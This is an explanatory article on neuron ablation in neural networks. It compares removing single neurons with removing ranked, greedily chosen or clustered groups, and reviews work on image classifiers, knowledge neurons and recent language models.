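# Ablating groups of neurons compared with ablating single neurons in neural networks

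## Neurons, concepts and what it means to ablate them

Ablation is a way of finding out what part of a neural network does. Researchers disable the part, run the network again on the same inputs and see how the output changes. They can disable one neuron or a group of neurons at once, and the results often differ. Removing one neuron may change almost nothing, even when removing it together with five others ruins a prediction. A group that seems to represent a single concept may also represent several others, in which case removing it damages those too.

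The idea of ablation comes from neuroscience, where researchers have long studied the brain through lesions, meaning natural or deliberate damage to one region. If a patient or an animal then loses some ability, they infer that the region takes part in it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical work on interpretability, treats ablation in artificial networks as the counterpart of this practice. Early neural network researchers used ablation mostly to demonstrate graceful degradation, the tendency of performance to decline gradually as damage spreads, as it does in brains. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) traces this property to work from the late 1980s.

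A brain lesion usually destroys a great many cells. Silencing one chosen neuron in a living brain is technically difficult, as Barrett, Morcos and Macke noted in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018). In an artificial network, a researcher can switch off any neuron and record how every other neuron reacts. Researchers can therefore choose how many neurons to remove, a number that the instruments largely determined in neuroscience. Some work on artificial networks still uses the term "lesion". *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) used "lesion" tests that cut all the weights into and out of a set of neurons, and measured the set's importance by the drop in accuracy.

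### A neuron as an activation times an output vector

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons, also called feed-forward layers) work on each token separately. They hold about two thirds of the model's parameters, according to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). Both types of layer read from the residual stream and add their output back to it.

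Inside an MLP layer, each neuron compares the incoming vector x with a fixed vector of its own, kᵢ. A nonlinear function σ turns the result of the comparison into one number, the activation aᵢ. The neuron then multiplies a second fixed vector, its output vector vᵢ, by that number. Leaving out constant terms, the output of a layer with n neurons is

y = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ, where aᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x).

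Training fixes the vectors kᵢ and vᵢ, so afterwards only the activations vary from one input to the next. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) introduced the interpretation of kᵢ as a key that matches some pattern in the text and vᵢ as the value that the layer retrieves when the pattern occurs. Many newer models compute the activation as a product of two numbers, a "gate" and an "up" value (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026). If the product is negative, the neuron subtracts its output vector, but the layer's output is still a sum with one term per neuron. Llama-3.1-8B, a much-studied open model from Meta, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in all.

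In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, the corresponding unit is a channel. Each channel applies one filter across the whole image, producing a map of activations with one value for each position. Ablating the channel blanks the entire map. Vision networks often end in fully connected layers, where a unit is again a single number.

### Where a concept can sit

Later layers receive only the sum, not its separate terms, so the network doesn't have to give each concept its own neuron. Gurnee and colleagues compare the possibilities with three theories of coding in the brain: local coding, in which one neuron stands for one thing; sparse coding, in which a small subset of neurons does; and population coding, in which the activity of a whole region matters. They looked for more than 100 features (properties of the text that most people would recognise) in seven language models,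 using classifiers that could use only a few neurons at a time. In the middle layers they found neurons that seemed dedicated to one feature, such as whether the text was Python code. In the early layers, features such as the compound "social security" depended on combinations of neurons.

A concept can also correspond to a direction, which is a weighted mixture of activations across many neurons. The concept is present to the extent that the layer's activations match this mixture, and no single neuron in it has to be informative alone. Individual neurons may still be more likely to carry meaning than arbitrary mixtures of them, because the function σ acts on each neuron separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that concepts need not align with neurons, but they found neurons to be as sparse a basis for analysis as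 the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained models that break activations down into more interpretable parts. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) uses an intermediate unit, describing features as sparse combinations of neurons that activate together, and reports that related features share some of these combinations.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by having multiple features share neurons.

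As a made-up example, suppose a layer has four neurons and has to register six phrases, including "social security". Four neurons form six different pairs, so each phrase can have its own pair. "Social security" might activate neurons 1 and 2, and another phrase neurons 1 and 3. Each neuron then fires for three phrases, which makes it polysemantic, but each pair corresponds to only one phrase. If all four neurons fire, the text could have contained the phrases for pairs 1–2 and 3–4, or those for 1–3 and 2–4. This ambiguity, a form of interference, does little harm when the phrases rarely occur together. Ablating neuron 1 halves the signal for three phrases but eliminates none of them. Ablating neurons 1 and 2 eliminates the signal for "social security", but also halves the signal for four of the other five phrases.

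Researchers disagree about how closely real language models resemble this example. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and notes that polysemantic neurons can arise even when neurons are not scarce. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field, Cammarata included, had misread its classic examples. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of one language model that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Tigges and colleagues, who work with Cammarata at the interpretability company Goodfire, likewise found that most neurons in another model have a single or dominant role, though they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic. Such figures depend heavily on the weakest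 activation counted and on what qualifies as a single job, as Cammarata acknowledges.

They also depend on whether one looks at what activates a neuron or at what it adds. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that promotes the token "John" for two unrelated kinds of prompt, those about who wrote the last of the four Gospels and those about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. That is encouraging for interpreting neurons, but removing the "John" neuron could plausibly weaken the model's recall of both facts.

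### Removing one neuron or a group

Ablating a neuron means fixing its activation at a value that does not depend on the current input. The simplest value is zero, but researchers also use the neuron's average activation or its activation on another input, and the choice can affect the results. In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) zero the column of the weight matrix that holds the neuron's output vector, which has the same effect as setting its activation aᵢ to zero. Group ablation ablates every neuron in a set during the same run of the model.

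When all the neurons in a group are in one layer, zero ablation deletes their terms from the sum, so the immediate change in y equals the sum of the changes from ablating each neuron separately. The change in the model's final prediction can be larger or smaller than the sum of the separate effects, because later layers apply nonlinear functions to the altered stream and other neurons may supply what the missing ones would have added.

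Scaling instead multiplies the activation by a constant, so the neuron still responds to the input, but more strongly or more weakly, unless the constant is zero, which is the same as zero ablation. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) reports the effects of both operations on sets of neurons associated with particular facts. Setting the activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31.17%. Ablation tests whether the model relies on the neurons as it normally runs, while doubling tests whether they can raise the answer's probability further than they normally do, which a neuron could do even if the model doesn't need it.

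A group is any set of neurons that researchers intervene on together, whether they chose the neurons from a ranking, by hand or at random. A cluster is a group produced by a clustering algorithm from weights, activations or scores. For example, Kavuri and colleagues sort all of a model's MLP neurons by how strongly each one activates for a vector that represents a concept. Neurons in a cluster are similar in the data the algorithm used, but this does not show that they do anything together.

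A community is a densely connected set of neurons in a graph. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, build such a graph for Llama-3.1-8B by linking two neurons when both influence the same predictions more often than expected from their separate frequencies. The neurons in a community need not be similar or share a layer. One community consists of six neurons in six different layers, which together promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Like a cluster, a community still needs a causal test, because the links are based on estimates of influence rather than on removing neurons.

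### Four measures of the effect

Accuracy is the share of test questions that the model answers correctly. In *Truth Neurons* (2025), zeroing a set of neurons associated with truthful answers lowered the average accuracy of small models to 54.25%, a drop of 10.49%. Accuracy is easy to interpret but coarse, because it changes only when the model's chosen answer changes. It doesn't show the effect of an ablation that leaves every correct answer only slightly ahead of the alternatives.

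The probability of a chosen answer captures such partial losses. In the same experiments, the average probability of the correct answer fell by 22.10%. Shilov and colleagues measured the probability of the token that the intact model ranked highest. On prompts ending in "an", this probability averaged 0.57, and removing the six-neuron community changed it by 0.42 on average.

The margin is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen alternative. Logits are the raw scores that a model gives to candidate tokens before converting them to probabilities. If only two answers are possible, an ablation that lowers the margin from 2 to 0 reduces the probability of the correct answer from 0.88 to 0.50, but one that lowers the margin from 6 to 4 reduces it only from 0.998 to 0.982. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability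 by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Choosing between probability and the margin can also change which parts of a model look important. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the MLP layers at one token position appeared considerably more important for factual recall when measured by probability than by the margin.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares the model's whole distribution over next tokens before the intervention, p, with the distribution after it, q:

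KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) · log( p(t) / q(t) ),

where the sum runs over all tokens t. It is zero when nothing has changed and has no upper limit. If a model gave two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an ablation makes them equal, the divergence is about 0.37. Removing the "an" community produced a median of 4.99, while removing six random neurons mostly left it near zero. Because KL divergence covers every token, it catches changes that a researcher did not think to look for. It does not indicate whether the prediction became better or worse, or whether the change had anything to do with the concept under study.

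### Why researchers act on groups

Kavuri and colleagues give two reasons for intervening on groups of neurons. If the neurons tied to a concept form tight clusters, removing a cluster might change the model's behaviour more efficiently and robustly than targeting neurons one by one. Testing neurons separately is also slow, because each removal requires running the model again on every prompt.

Their other reason is that a neuron may contribute only part of a concept and become significant only in combination with others. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) describes an extreme case, "degenerate" knowledge neurons, which it defines as sets in which suppressing any smaller part has no significant effect on the model's answer, but suppressing the whole set significantly lowers the answer's probability. A search that removes one neuron at a time would miss every neuron in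 such a set.

In one case involving vision networks, ablating single units and ablating groups led to different conclusions. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes single-unit ablations that suggested units selective for one image class were no more important than unselective ones. A later study confirmed this for single units, but its cumulative ablations suggested that selectivity was mildly beneficial.

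The case for ablating groups probably gets stronger as models grow. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) found that suppressing the neurons associated with subject–verb agreement had a weaker effect in LLaMA-2 than in the smaller GPT-2, and attributed this to the smaller relative importance of each neuron in the larger model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many neurons a model must keep active on each token to limit the rise in its prediction error to 2.9%. The count rose from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest, even though the share of neurons needed fell.

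Researchers cannot try every group, however. Llama-3.1-8B has about 105 billion pairs of neurons, before counting larger groups, so any study of groups has to start with a method for choosing which groups to remove.

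## Removing neurons one at a time, and sets made by ranking them

The simplest way to choose a group is to score each neuron separately and take those with the highest scores. This works well only if the effect of removing a neuron alone predicts its effect in a group well. Much of the early evidence about single-neuron effects comes from image classifiers.

### Single units in image classifiers

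Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, asked whether highly specialised units matter more to a network than other units. They studied a small network that classifies handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network that sorts photographs into ten classes, and a 50-layer network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the network's overall performance fell.

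They measured how specialised each unit was with an index modelled on ones from neuroscience:

selectivity = (m₁ − m₀) / (m₁ + m₀),

where m₁ is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and m₀ is its mean activation on all other classes. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1. If a unit averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else, its selectivity is 0.5.

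Selectivity was a poor guide to importance. In the digit network, its rank correlation with the damage from removing a unit was 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect. In the ten-class network the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, though this came mostly from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues warned that trying to understand networks through their most selective units might be misleading.

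They also removed units cumulatively, in random order, and plotted accuracy against the number removed. This cumulative ablation curve starts at the intact network's accuracy and ends at chance. The curves fell faster for networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. Across 192 ten-class networks with different training settings, the area under the curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images. A curve from random orderings measures how much a network depends on its units in general but doesn't identify the units that matter for a particular class.

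Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy can hide large losses on particular classes. They examined AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing one unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. A unit's selectivity still did not predict the overall loss from removing it, but it did predict the largest loss on any single class well.

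The largest of 365 class losses will look substantial partly by chance, especially with only 200 test images per class. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared removing single units with removing random directions, using the maximum class loss in both cases. To remove a random direction, they applied a random rotation to the layer's activations, set one coordinate to zero and reversed the rotation. This erases a random mixture of units instead of a single unit. Removing real units produced larger maximum losses, so the damage to particular classes was not just an effect of searching through many classes. The result also suggests that units are a better basis for studying this network than arbitrary directions.

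### Taking the top k

To turn single-neuron results into a group, researchers rank the neurons by a score and take the first k. The score can be the damage from removing the neuron, or an estimate of that damage that takes less compute. It can also measure how strongly the neuron responds to a concept, as in the ranking Kavuri and colleagues use in NEAT. A neuron can respond strongly to a concept without having much effect on the output, so ranking by response and ranking by damage can produce quite different groups.

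Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, used VGG-16, a larger convolutional network trained on the same 365 kinds of place. They removed each of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer in turn and ranked the units by how much damage each removal did. For the class "ski resort", the four units whose removal did the most damage detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers ranked the units on training images and tested the resulting groups on other images, so that quirks of the test images could not explain a group's effect.

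| Units removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance 50%) | Naming the scene among all 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing the top four units lowered ski resort accuracy to 64.0%. The top 20 were close to necessary and sufficient for this one distinction, at least within their layer. Other classes showed the same pattern. Removing a class's top 20 units lowered accuracy on that class to an average of 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by an average of 3.6 points.

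The objection that Zhou and colleagues raised also applies to the seemingly negligible loss of 0.7 points across all classes. Ski resorts make up 1/365 of the test images, so failing on all of them could lower all-class accuracy by at most 0.27 points. More than half of the loss must therefore have come from other scenes, and the average doesn't show which ones. The groups for different classes also overlap heavily, so a small group can be crucial to one class without being exclusive to it. Each of the 365 classes has a group of 20 units drawn from the same 512, so the average unit belongs to about 14 groups.

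Bau and colleagues also ranked units by how well their activity matched a concept, in a network that generates pictures of churches. Removing the 20 units that best matched trees reduced the area of trees in the pictures by 53.3%, while buildings and other objects stayed largely unchanged. The network filled in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden. Nearly half of the tree area remained, so those 20 units are not the only part of the network that helps to draw trees.

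### Knowledge neurons

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* applied a similar approach to facts in BERT, a language model from Google that fills in blanks in a text. The model has 36,864 MLP neurons. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", the researchers gave each neuron the attribution score

score(i) = aᵢ ∫₀¹ P′(αaᵢ) dα,

where aᵢ is the neuron's normal activation, P is the probability of the correct answer as a function of that activation, and P′ is its derivative. As α goes from 0 to 1, the activation rises from zero to its normal value, and the integral adds up the resulting changes in probability. The total is P(aᵢ) − P(0), which is exactly how much the probability would fall if the researchers zeroed this neuron alone. In practice they approximated the integral in 20 steps. The method is therefore close to ranking neurons by the effect of removing each one.

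For each prompt, the researchers kept the neurons that scored more than 20% of the maximum. They then compared several wordings of the same fact and kept only the neurons that appeared for most of them, to exclude neurons that responded to the wording. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. The researchers adjusted the threshold for each relation, such as "capital of", until the average lay between two and five, so the figure doesn't show how many neurons a fact needs.

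Suppressing these neurons lowered the correct answer's probability by an average of 29% in relative terms, for example from 0.50 to about 0.355. Suppressing groups of nearly the same size, chosen by how active the neurons were, lowered it by only 1.47%. This shows that the ranking found influential neurons, and that strong activation alone is a poor guide to influence. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with only 0.09 for two facts with different relations.

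The researchers also tried to change the model's answers by altering the output vectors of about four neurons per fact, subtracting a representation of the old answer and adding one of a new answer. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they altered random neurons. To erase a whole relation, they removed the 20 neurons that appeared most often across its facts. They measured the effect using perplexity, which is higher when the model gives the right answers less probability. Removing the neurons for places of birth raised perplexity by 106.6% for that relation and by only 1.1% for other relations. For work locations, the increases were 141.2% and 10.1%, so some groups were much less selective than others.

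### The case against knowledge neurons

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* found that the same method also identifies neurons for grammar. In BERT, it identified one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural words "these" and "those". Suppressing the plural neuron also made other plural words less likely, such as "both" and "several", which the search had not included.

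Despite these shifts in probability, suppression rarely changed the model's choice between a grammatical and an ungrammatical word. In the most affected of four tests, the share of correct choices fell from 100% to 94.8%. The paper also cites other researchers' tests on larger models, in which edits to knowledge neurons changed a factual answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases. In their critique, Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons hold "token expression patterns" (tendencies to produce certain words in certain contexts) rather than knowledge.

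The low rate of changed answers is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it seems, because the method deliberately selects only a handful of neurons. A fact or rule that depended on 50 neurons would survive the removal of four. The neurons' responses are better evidence. Suppressing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which often precedes plural nouns but doesn't require one, as in "scattered rioting". This suggests that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together more closely than it tracks a grammatical rule.

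Niu and colleagues found similar problems with ROME, a method that edits a model's MLP weights directly instead of suppressing chosen neurons. After one edit, GPT-2 XL named Rome as the capital of Canada, but it still described Ottawa as Canada's capital when the sentence began with "Ottawa". Another edit made the model recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". A person who had changed their mind about either fact would presumably give consistent answers, so these edits are hard to describe as changes in knowledge.

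They found that suppression has less effect in LLaMA-2 than in the smaller GPT-2. But for one test of subject–verb agreement, they list only one neuron for singular verbs and three for plural verbs in LLaMA-2, compared with five and ten in GPT-2. The weaker effect could therefore come from removing fewer neurons as well as from each neuron mattering less. Separating these explanations would require measuring the effect of removing progressively larger groups in both models.

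*Darkness Visible* (2026) goes further, arguing that knowledge neurons direct the flow of information instead of storing it. It repeated the attribution method on 20 factual prompts in one layer of 3,072 neurons. Eight neurons each ranked in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts. If the neurons stored particular facts, different neurons should have ranked highly for different prompts. Four of the eight have the same layer and index as neurons that Niu and colleagues list for grammatical agreement in GPT-2, so the two papers probably found some of the same neurons. If so, some neurons rank highly for both facts and grammar, which fits a general function better than storage.

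Zeroing the top 20 neurons also raised the probability of the correct answer, by 8.0 percentage points on average. *Darkness Visible* attributes this to the neurons' tendency to promote common function words, which compete with the answer. If the ranking used signed scores, removing any neuron with a positive score by itself should have lowered the probability, and the increase would mean that the group behaved differently from its members. If the ranking used the size of each neuron's effect in either direction, the top 20 may have included neurons that worked against the answer. In either case, a test on 20 prompts and one layer is too small to establish what such neurons do in language models generally.

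### Tests on recent models

Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, tested much larger groups in seven open models, including Qwen3, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS. They used seven tasks, three in law and one each in mathematics, medicine, physical common sense and translation. They calculated each neuron's attribution score by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the correct answer's probability. This score uses the slope at the neuron's normal activation to estimate the effect of zeroing it. The estimate is less accurate than following the whole path from zero, but a single backward pass gives scores for all neurons. They averaged the scores over training examples and measured the damage on separate test examples.

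Removing up to about 100 of the top-ranked neurons made little difference to accuracy, but accuracy collapsed as the number removed rose from about 100 to 1,000. Removing the top 0.5% cut Qwen3-14B's mathematics score from 86.35% to 0.23%, while removing the same number of random neurons left it at 84.69%. The groups contained 1,305 to 9,338 neurons, depending on the model. Onami and colleagues use "neuron" more broadly than most of the work described so far, because they include coordinates of the attention layers. In Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo 3, many of the top-ranked neurons were in the attention layers.

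The first 100 neurons may matter even though the curve starts flat, because the correct answer can lose some of its margin without affecting accuracy, as long as it stays ahead. Answers that start with larger margins would also fail later than others. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a pattern in two Llama-2 models that fits this explanation. Deactivating more of the neurons associated with a relation made the models fail on more of its facts, and the number of neurons needed varied considerably from fact to fact. A curve of the average margin would show whether the early removals had any effect.

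The collapse is also difficult to interpret. The common-sense test offers two answers, so a model that guessed would score about 50%, but Llama-3.1-8B scored 0% after losing the top 0.5% of its neurons. It had probably stopped giving usable answers, which is different from losing its common sense. On the same test, the intact GPT-OSS-20B scored only 11.21%, and removing random neurons raised its score to 38.85%. At least some of these scores therefore seem to depend on whether the model answers in the expected form, as well as on whether it can work out the answer.

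Some neurons ranked highly for all seven tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, 2,055 of the 5,570 neurons in each group were common to every task, though GPT-OSS-20B had none. In the two Qwen3 models, removing the group for one task ruined performance on nearly all the others. When Onami and colleagues left these shared neurons out of the groups they removed, the damage was largely confined to the task used for the ranking. In Qwen3-8B, this meant leaving out only 316 of 5,529 neurons. Ranking neurons by their effect on one task will also select any that the model needs for everything, unless researchers use rankings for other tasks to exclude them.

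Ablating a large group of neurons is not always necessary. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for "entity cells", single neurons that respond to one person, place or other named thing. The title refers to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. For each of 200 well-known entities, they gave Qwen2.5-7B varied prompts and looked for the neuron that activated most strongly and consistently at the end of the name. They scored each neuron by the square of its average activation divided by the standard deviation across prompts, after adjusting for its usual activity.

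Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 reduced the model's normalised recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, but left recall about Trump at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed the researchers' test for this kind of selective effect. In another experiment, they replaced the name in a question with "X" and activated one neuron at that position. For questions that the model could answer with the name present, the right answer was among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated a neuron for the wrong entity. Activating the top five neurons instead of the top one increased the number of entities that passed only from 41 to 42 out of 79.

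This is good evidence that one neuron can sometimes be enough to bring up facts about an entity. The evidence that the neuron is necessary is weaker, because multiplying its activation by −3 removes its contribution and also adds the opposite at three times the strength. That could disrupt recall even if simply removing the neuron would not. The search selected the same neuron for "Troy" and "Helen of Troy", which suggests that it sometimes found a neuron for the last word of a name. The causal effects were also weaker in the other six models, so single-neuron control may be unusual.

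### Why the k best neurons may not be the best set of k

Choosing the neurons with the largest separate effects may not produce a good group, even if those effects are measured perfectly. Suppose a model prefers the correct answer by a margin of 4, and three neurons support that answer. Neuron A, in an early layer, responds to a name. Neuron B, in a later layer, fires only if A has fired, and adds 3 to the margin. Neuron C adds 2 independently. The rest of the model contributes −1.

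| Neurons removed | Margin left | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| A and B | 1 | 3 |
| A and C | −1 | 5 |
| B and C | −1 | 5 |

A and B have the highest scores, so they form the top-2 group. They perform two steps of the same computation, and removing either one stops it. Removing both leaves the margin at 1, and the model still answers correctly. Removing C, the lowest scorer, together with either A or B makes the answer wrong.

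A greedy search avoids this mistake by measuring the neurons again after each removal. Once A is gone, removing B changes nothing, so the search chooses C next. Zhou and colleagues used this procedure on AlexNet, at each step removing the unit whose loss most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Removing five units lowered that accuracy by about 28% on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%, while removing random units made a negligible difference. These figures may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers seem to have chosen the units and measured the damage on the same images. They also didn't report how much less a simple top-k group would have lowered accuracy.

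Greedy search takes a lot of computation in a large model. Choosing 100 of the roughly 459,000 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B by actually removing each candidate at every step would take nearly 46 million runs per prompt, compared with 459,000 to rank the neurons once. Recalculating attribution scores after each removal would take far less computation but would introduce errors because the scores are estimates.

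Neither method reliably finds neurons that act as backups for each other. Suppose A and B could each supply the same 3 points of the margin without the other. Removing either alone would have no effect, so both would rank below C, and removing just one of them would still have no effect after a greedy search had removed C. Removing A and B together would lower the margin by 3, more than removing C would. Degenerate knowledge neurons in language models are an example.

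Training can encourage such backups. Dropout randomly silences some units at each training step, and Morcos and colleagues suggested that a network could withstand this by copying information into several units. Their networks trained on digits lost little accuracy until the fraction of units removed exceeded roughly the fraction that dropout had silenced in training. Beyond that point, the networks that had memorised random labels deteriorated much faster than the others. Zhou and colleagues found that adding dropout to one layer of AlexNet greatly reduced the largest accuracy loss that removing a single unit from that layer caused in any class.

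## Groups found by clustering weights or activations

A ranking scores each neuron separately, so it can miss neurons that compensate for one another when one is removed. A clustering algorithm instead groups neurons using measurements of how similar or how strongly connected each pair is. If similar neurons also process the same concept, removing a cluster should remove most of the network's processing of that concept.

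A clustering algorithm will usually return clusters even for random data, so finding clusters is not evidence that they are meaningful. The clusters also depend on the measure of similarity. Researchers have compared neurons by their weights, by their activity on the same inputs and by their effects on the output.

### Similarity in weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated image classifiers as graphs with one node per neuron. Two neurons in adjacent layers have a link whose strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. Good clusters have strong links inside them and weak links between them, which the researchers measured with the normalised cut:

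n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ),

where the sum runs over the clusters Xᵢ. W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the links that leave the cluster. To get vol(Xᵢ), one adds up the strengths of each member's links, inside and outside the cluster, and sums these totals over the members. Each term is 0 for an isolated cluster and 1 for a cluster with no internal links.

For example, suppose neurons P and Q in one layer feed neurons R and S in the next. The weights are 3 from P to R and from Q to S, and 1 from P to S and from Q to R. Each neuron's links add up to 4, so any pair of neurons has a vol of 8. Splitting the neurons into {P, R} and {Q, S} cuts links with a total strength of 2, so the n-cut is 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5. Splitting them into {P, Q} and {R, S} cuts every link, so the n-cut is 8/8 + 8/8 = 2. This method therefore groups neurons that pass signals to each other, even if their weights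 are not similar. Changing a weight from 3 to −3 doesn't change the n-cut, so a neuron can share a cluster with one that it suppresses.

Finding the clusters with the lowest n-cut is too slow in a real network, so Filan and colleagues used an approximation called spectral clustering. It has three steps:

1. Put the link strengths in a matrix A and each neuron's total in a diagonal matrix D, and compute D⁻¹(D − A).
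2. Take the k eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. They supply k coordinates for each neuron, and tightly connected neurons get similar coordinates.
3. Sort the neurons into k clusters with k-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre and then recalculates the centres.

Any unevenness in the weights produces some clustering, so the researchers compared each network with copies in which they had shuffled the weights within each layer. Small fully connected networks trained with dropout often had a lower n-cut than all 50 of their shuffled copies. Six large networks trained on ImageNet reliably had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 copies. Mid-sized convolutional networks were mostly no more clustered than their copies, unless training combined dropout with pruning, which deletes weak weights.

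An experiment by Filan and colleagues suggests that clusters may form when a network can process parts of its input separately. They trained networks on pictures of two digits side by side. In one version, the digits were unrelated and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it could process the halves separately before combining the results. Relative to their shuffled copies, these networks were more clusterable than networks trained on two digits of the same class. But the researchers didn't check whether each cluster handled one half, and the n-cut alone cannot show what a cluster does.

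### Similarity in activity

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MoEfication*, wanted to make language models faster by computing only the neurons each input needs. In Google's T5-Large, 90% of inputs activated fewer than 5% of the MLP neurons. The researchers divided each MLP layer into "experts" of 32 neurons, and a small program called a router chose a few experts for each input and skipped the rest. This saves the most computation when neurons that fire together are in the same expert.

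They tried two ways of forming experts. The first applies k-means to the neurons' input weights, the vectors kᵢ, adjusted so that all clusters have the same size. Two neurons with similar input weights compare the incoming vector with nearly the same pattern, so they should fire on similar inputs. The second measures joint activity directly. It links neurons i and j with a strength of

s(i, j) = Σ aᵢ(x) · aⱼ(x),

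where the sum runs over the training inputs x on which both neurons are active. An algorithm then divides this graph into equal parts with strong internal links. Because the products are larger for neurons with large activations, the links reflect the strength of the two neurons' activity as well as how often they fire together.

The researchers compared these experts with arbitrary groups of 32 neurons, keeping 20% of the neurons active on each input. In one version, a trained router chose the experts. In another, the choice depended on how closely the input matched the input weights of one randomly chosen neuron in each expert. The intact model scored 81.3% on RACE, a reading comprehension test.

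| How the neurons were grouped | Accuracy with a trained router | Accuracy when one random member guided the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrarily | 75.0% | 29.2% |
| By input weights | 78.7% | 41.8% |
| By joint activity | 79.0% | 54.7% |

The trained router's results are weak evidence for meaningful clusters, because arbitrary groups did almost as well. So few neurons are active on any input that keeping a fifth of the layer's neurons preserves most of its output almost regardless of the grouping. The last column is more informative, because one neuron predicts much better when the rest of its expert is needed if the experts group neurons that are active together. That column also supports grouping by activity more strongly than grouping by input weights, although both methods did about equally well with the trained router.

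In another test, on T5-Small, some experts were active on more than 80% of inputs and others on fewer than 10%. The inputs that activated the rarely used experts resembled each other, while those that activated the most used experts did not. A cluster of neurons that fire together may therefore serve some general purpose rather than represent a particular concept.

### Similarity in effect

Neither joint activity nor input weights show what a neuron does to the output. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared measures based on how neurons respond to inputs, which they call upstream, with measures based on how neurons affect outputs, which they call downstream. They used four basic measures, each with and without normalisation:

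| Measure | Type | Two neurons are similar if |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | Upstream | their activations rise and fall together across inputs |
| Input sensitivity | Upstream | small changes to the same pixels alter both activations |
| Output sensitivity | Downstream | small changes to either activation alter the same output scores |
| Loss Hessian | Downstream | changing one activation alters how much the other affects the network's error |

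The researchers trained 270 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and kept the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy. For each layer and measure, they searched for clusters whose neurons were more similar to each other than one would expect from each neuron's overall similarity to the others in the layer. They then scored how well the clusters from different measures matched within the same layer of the same network, so any mismatch came from the choice of measure or the search for clusters.

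They had expected all the measures to give broadly consistent results. The upstream measures mostly agreed with each other, as did the downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the two types. This division was slightly stronger in 500 networks with random weights, so training did not create it.

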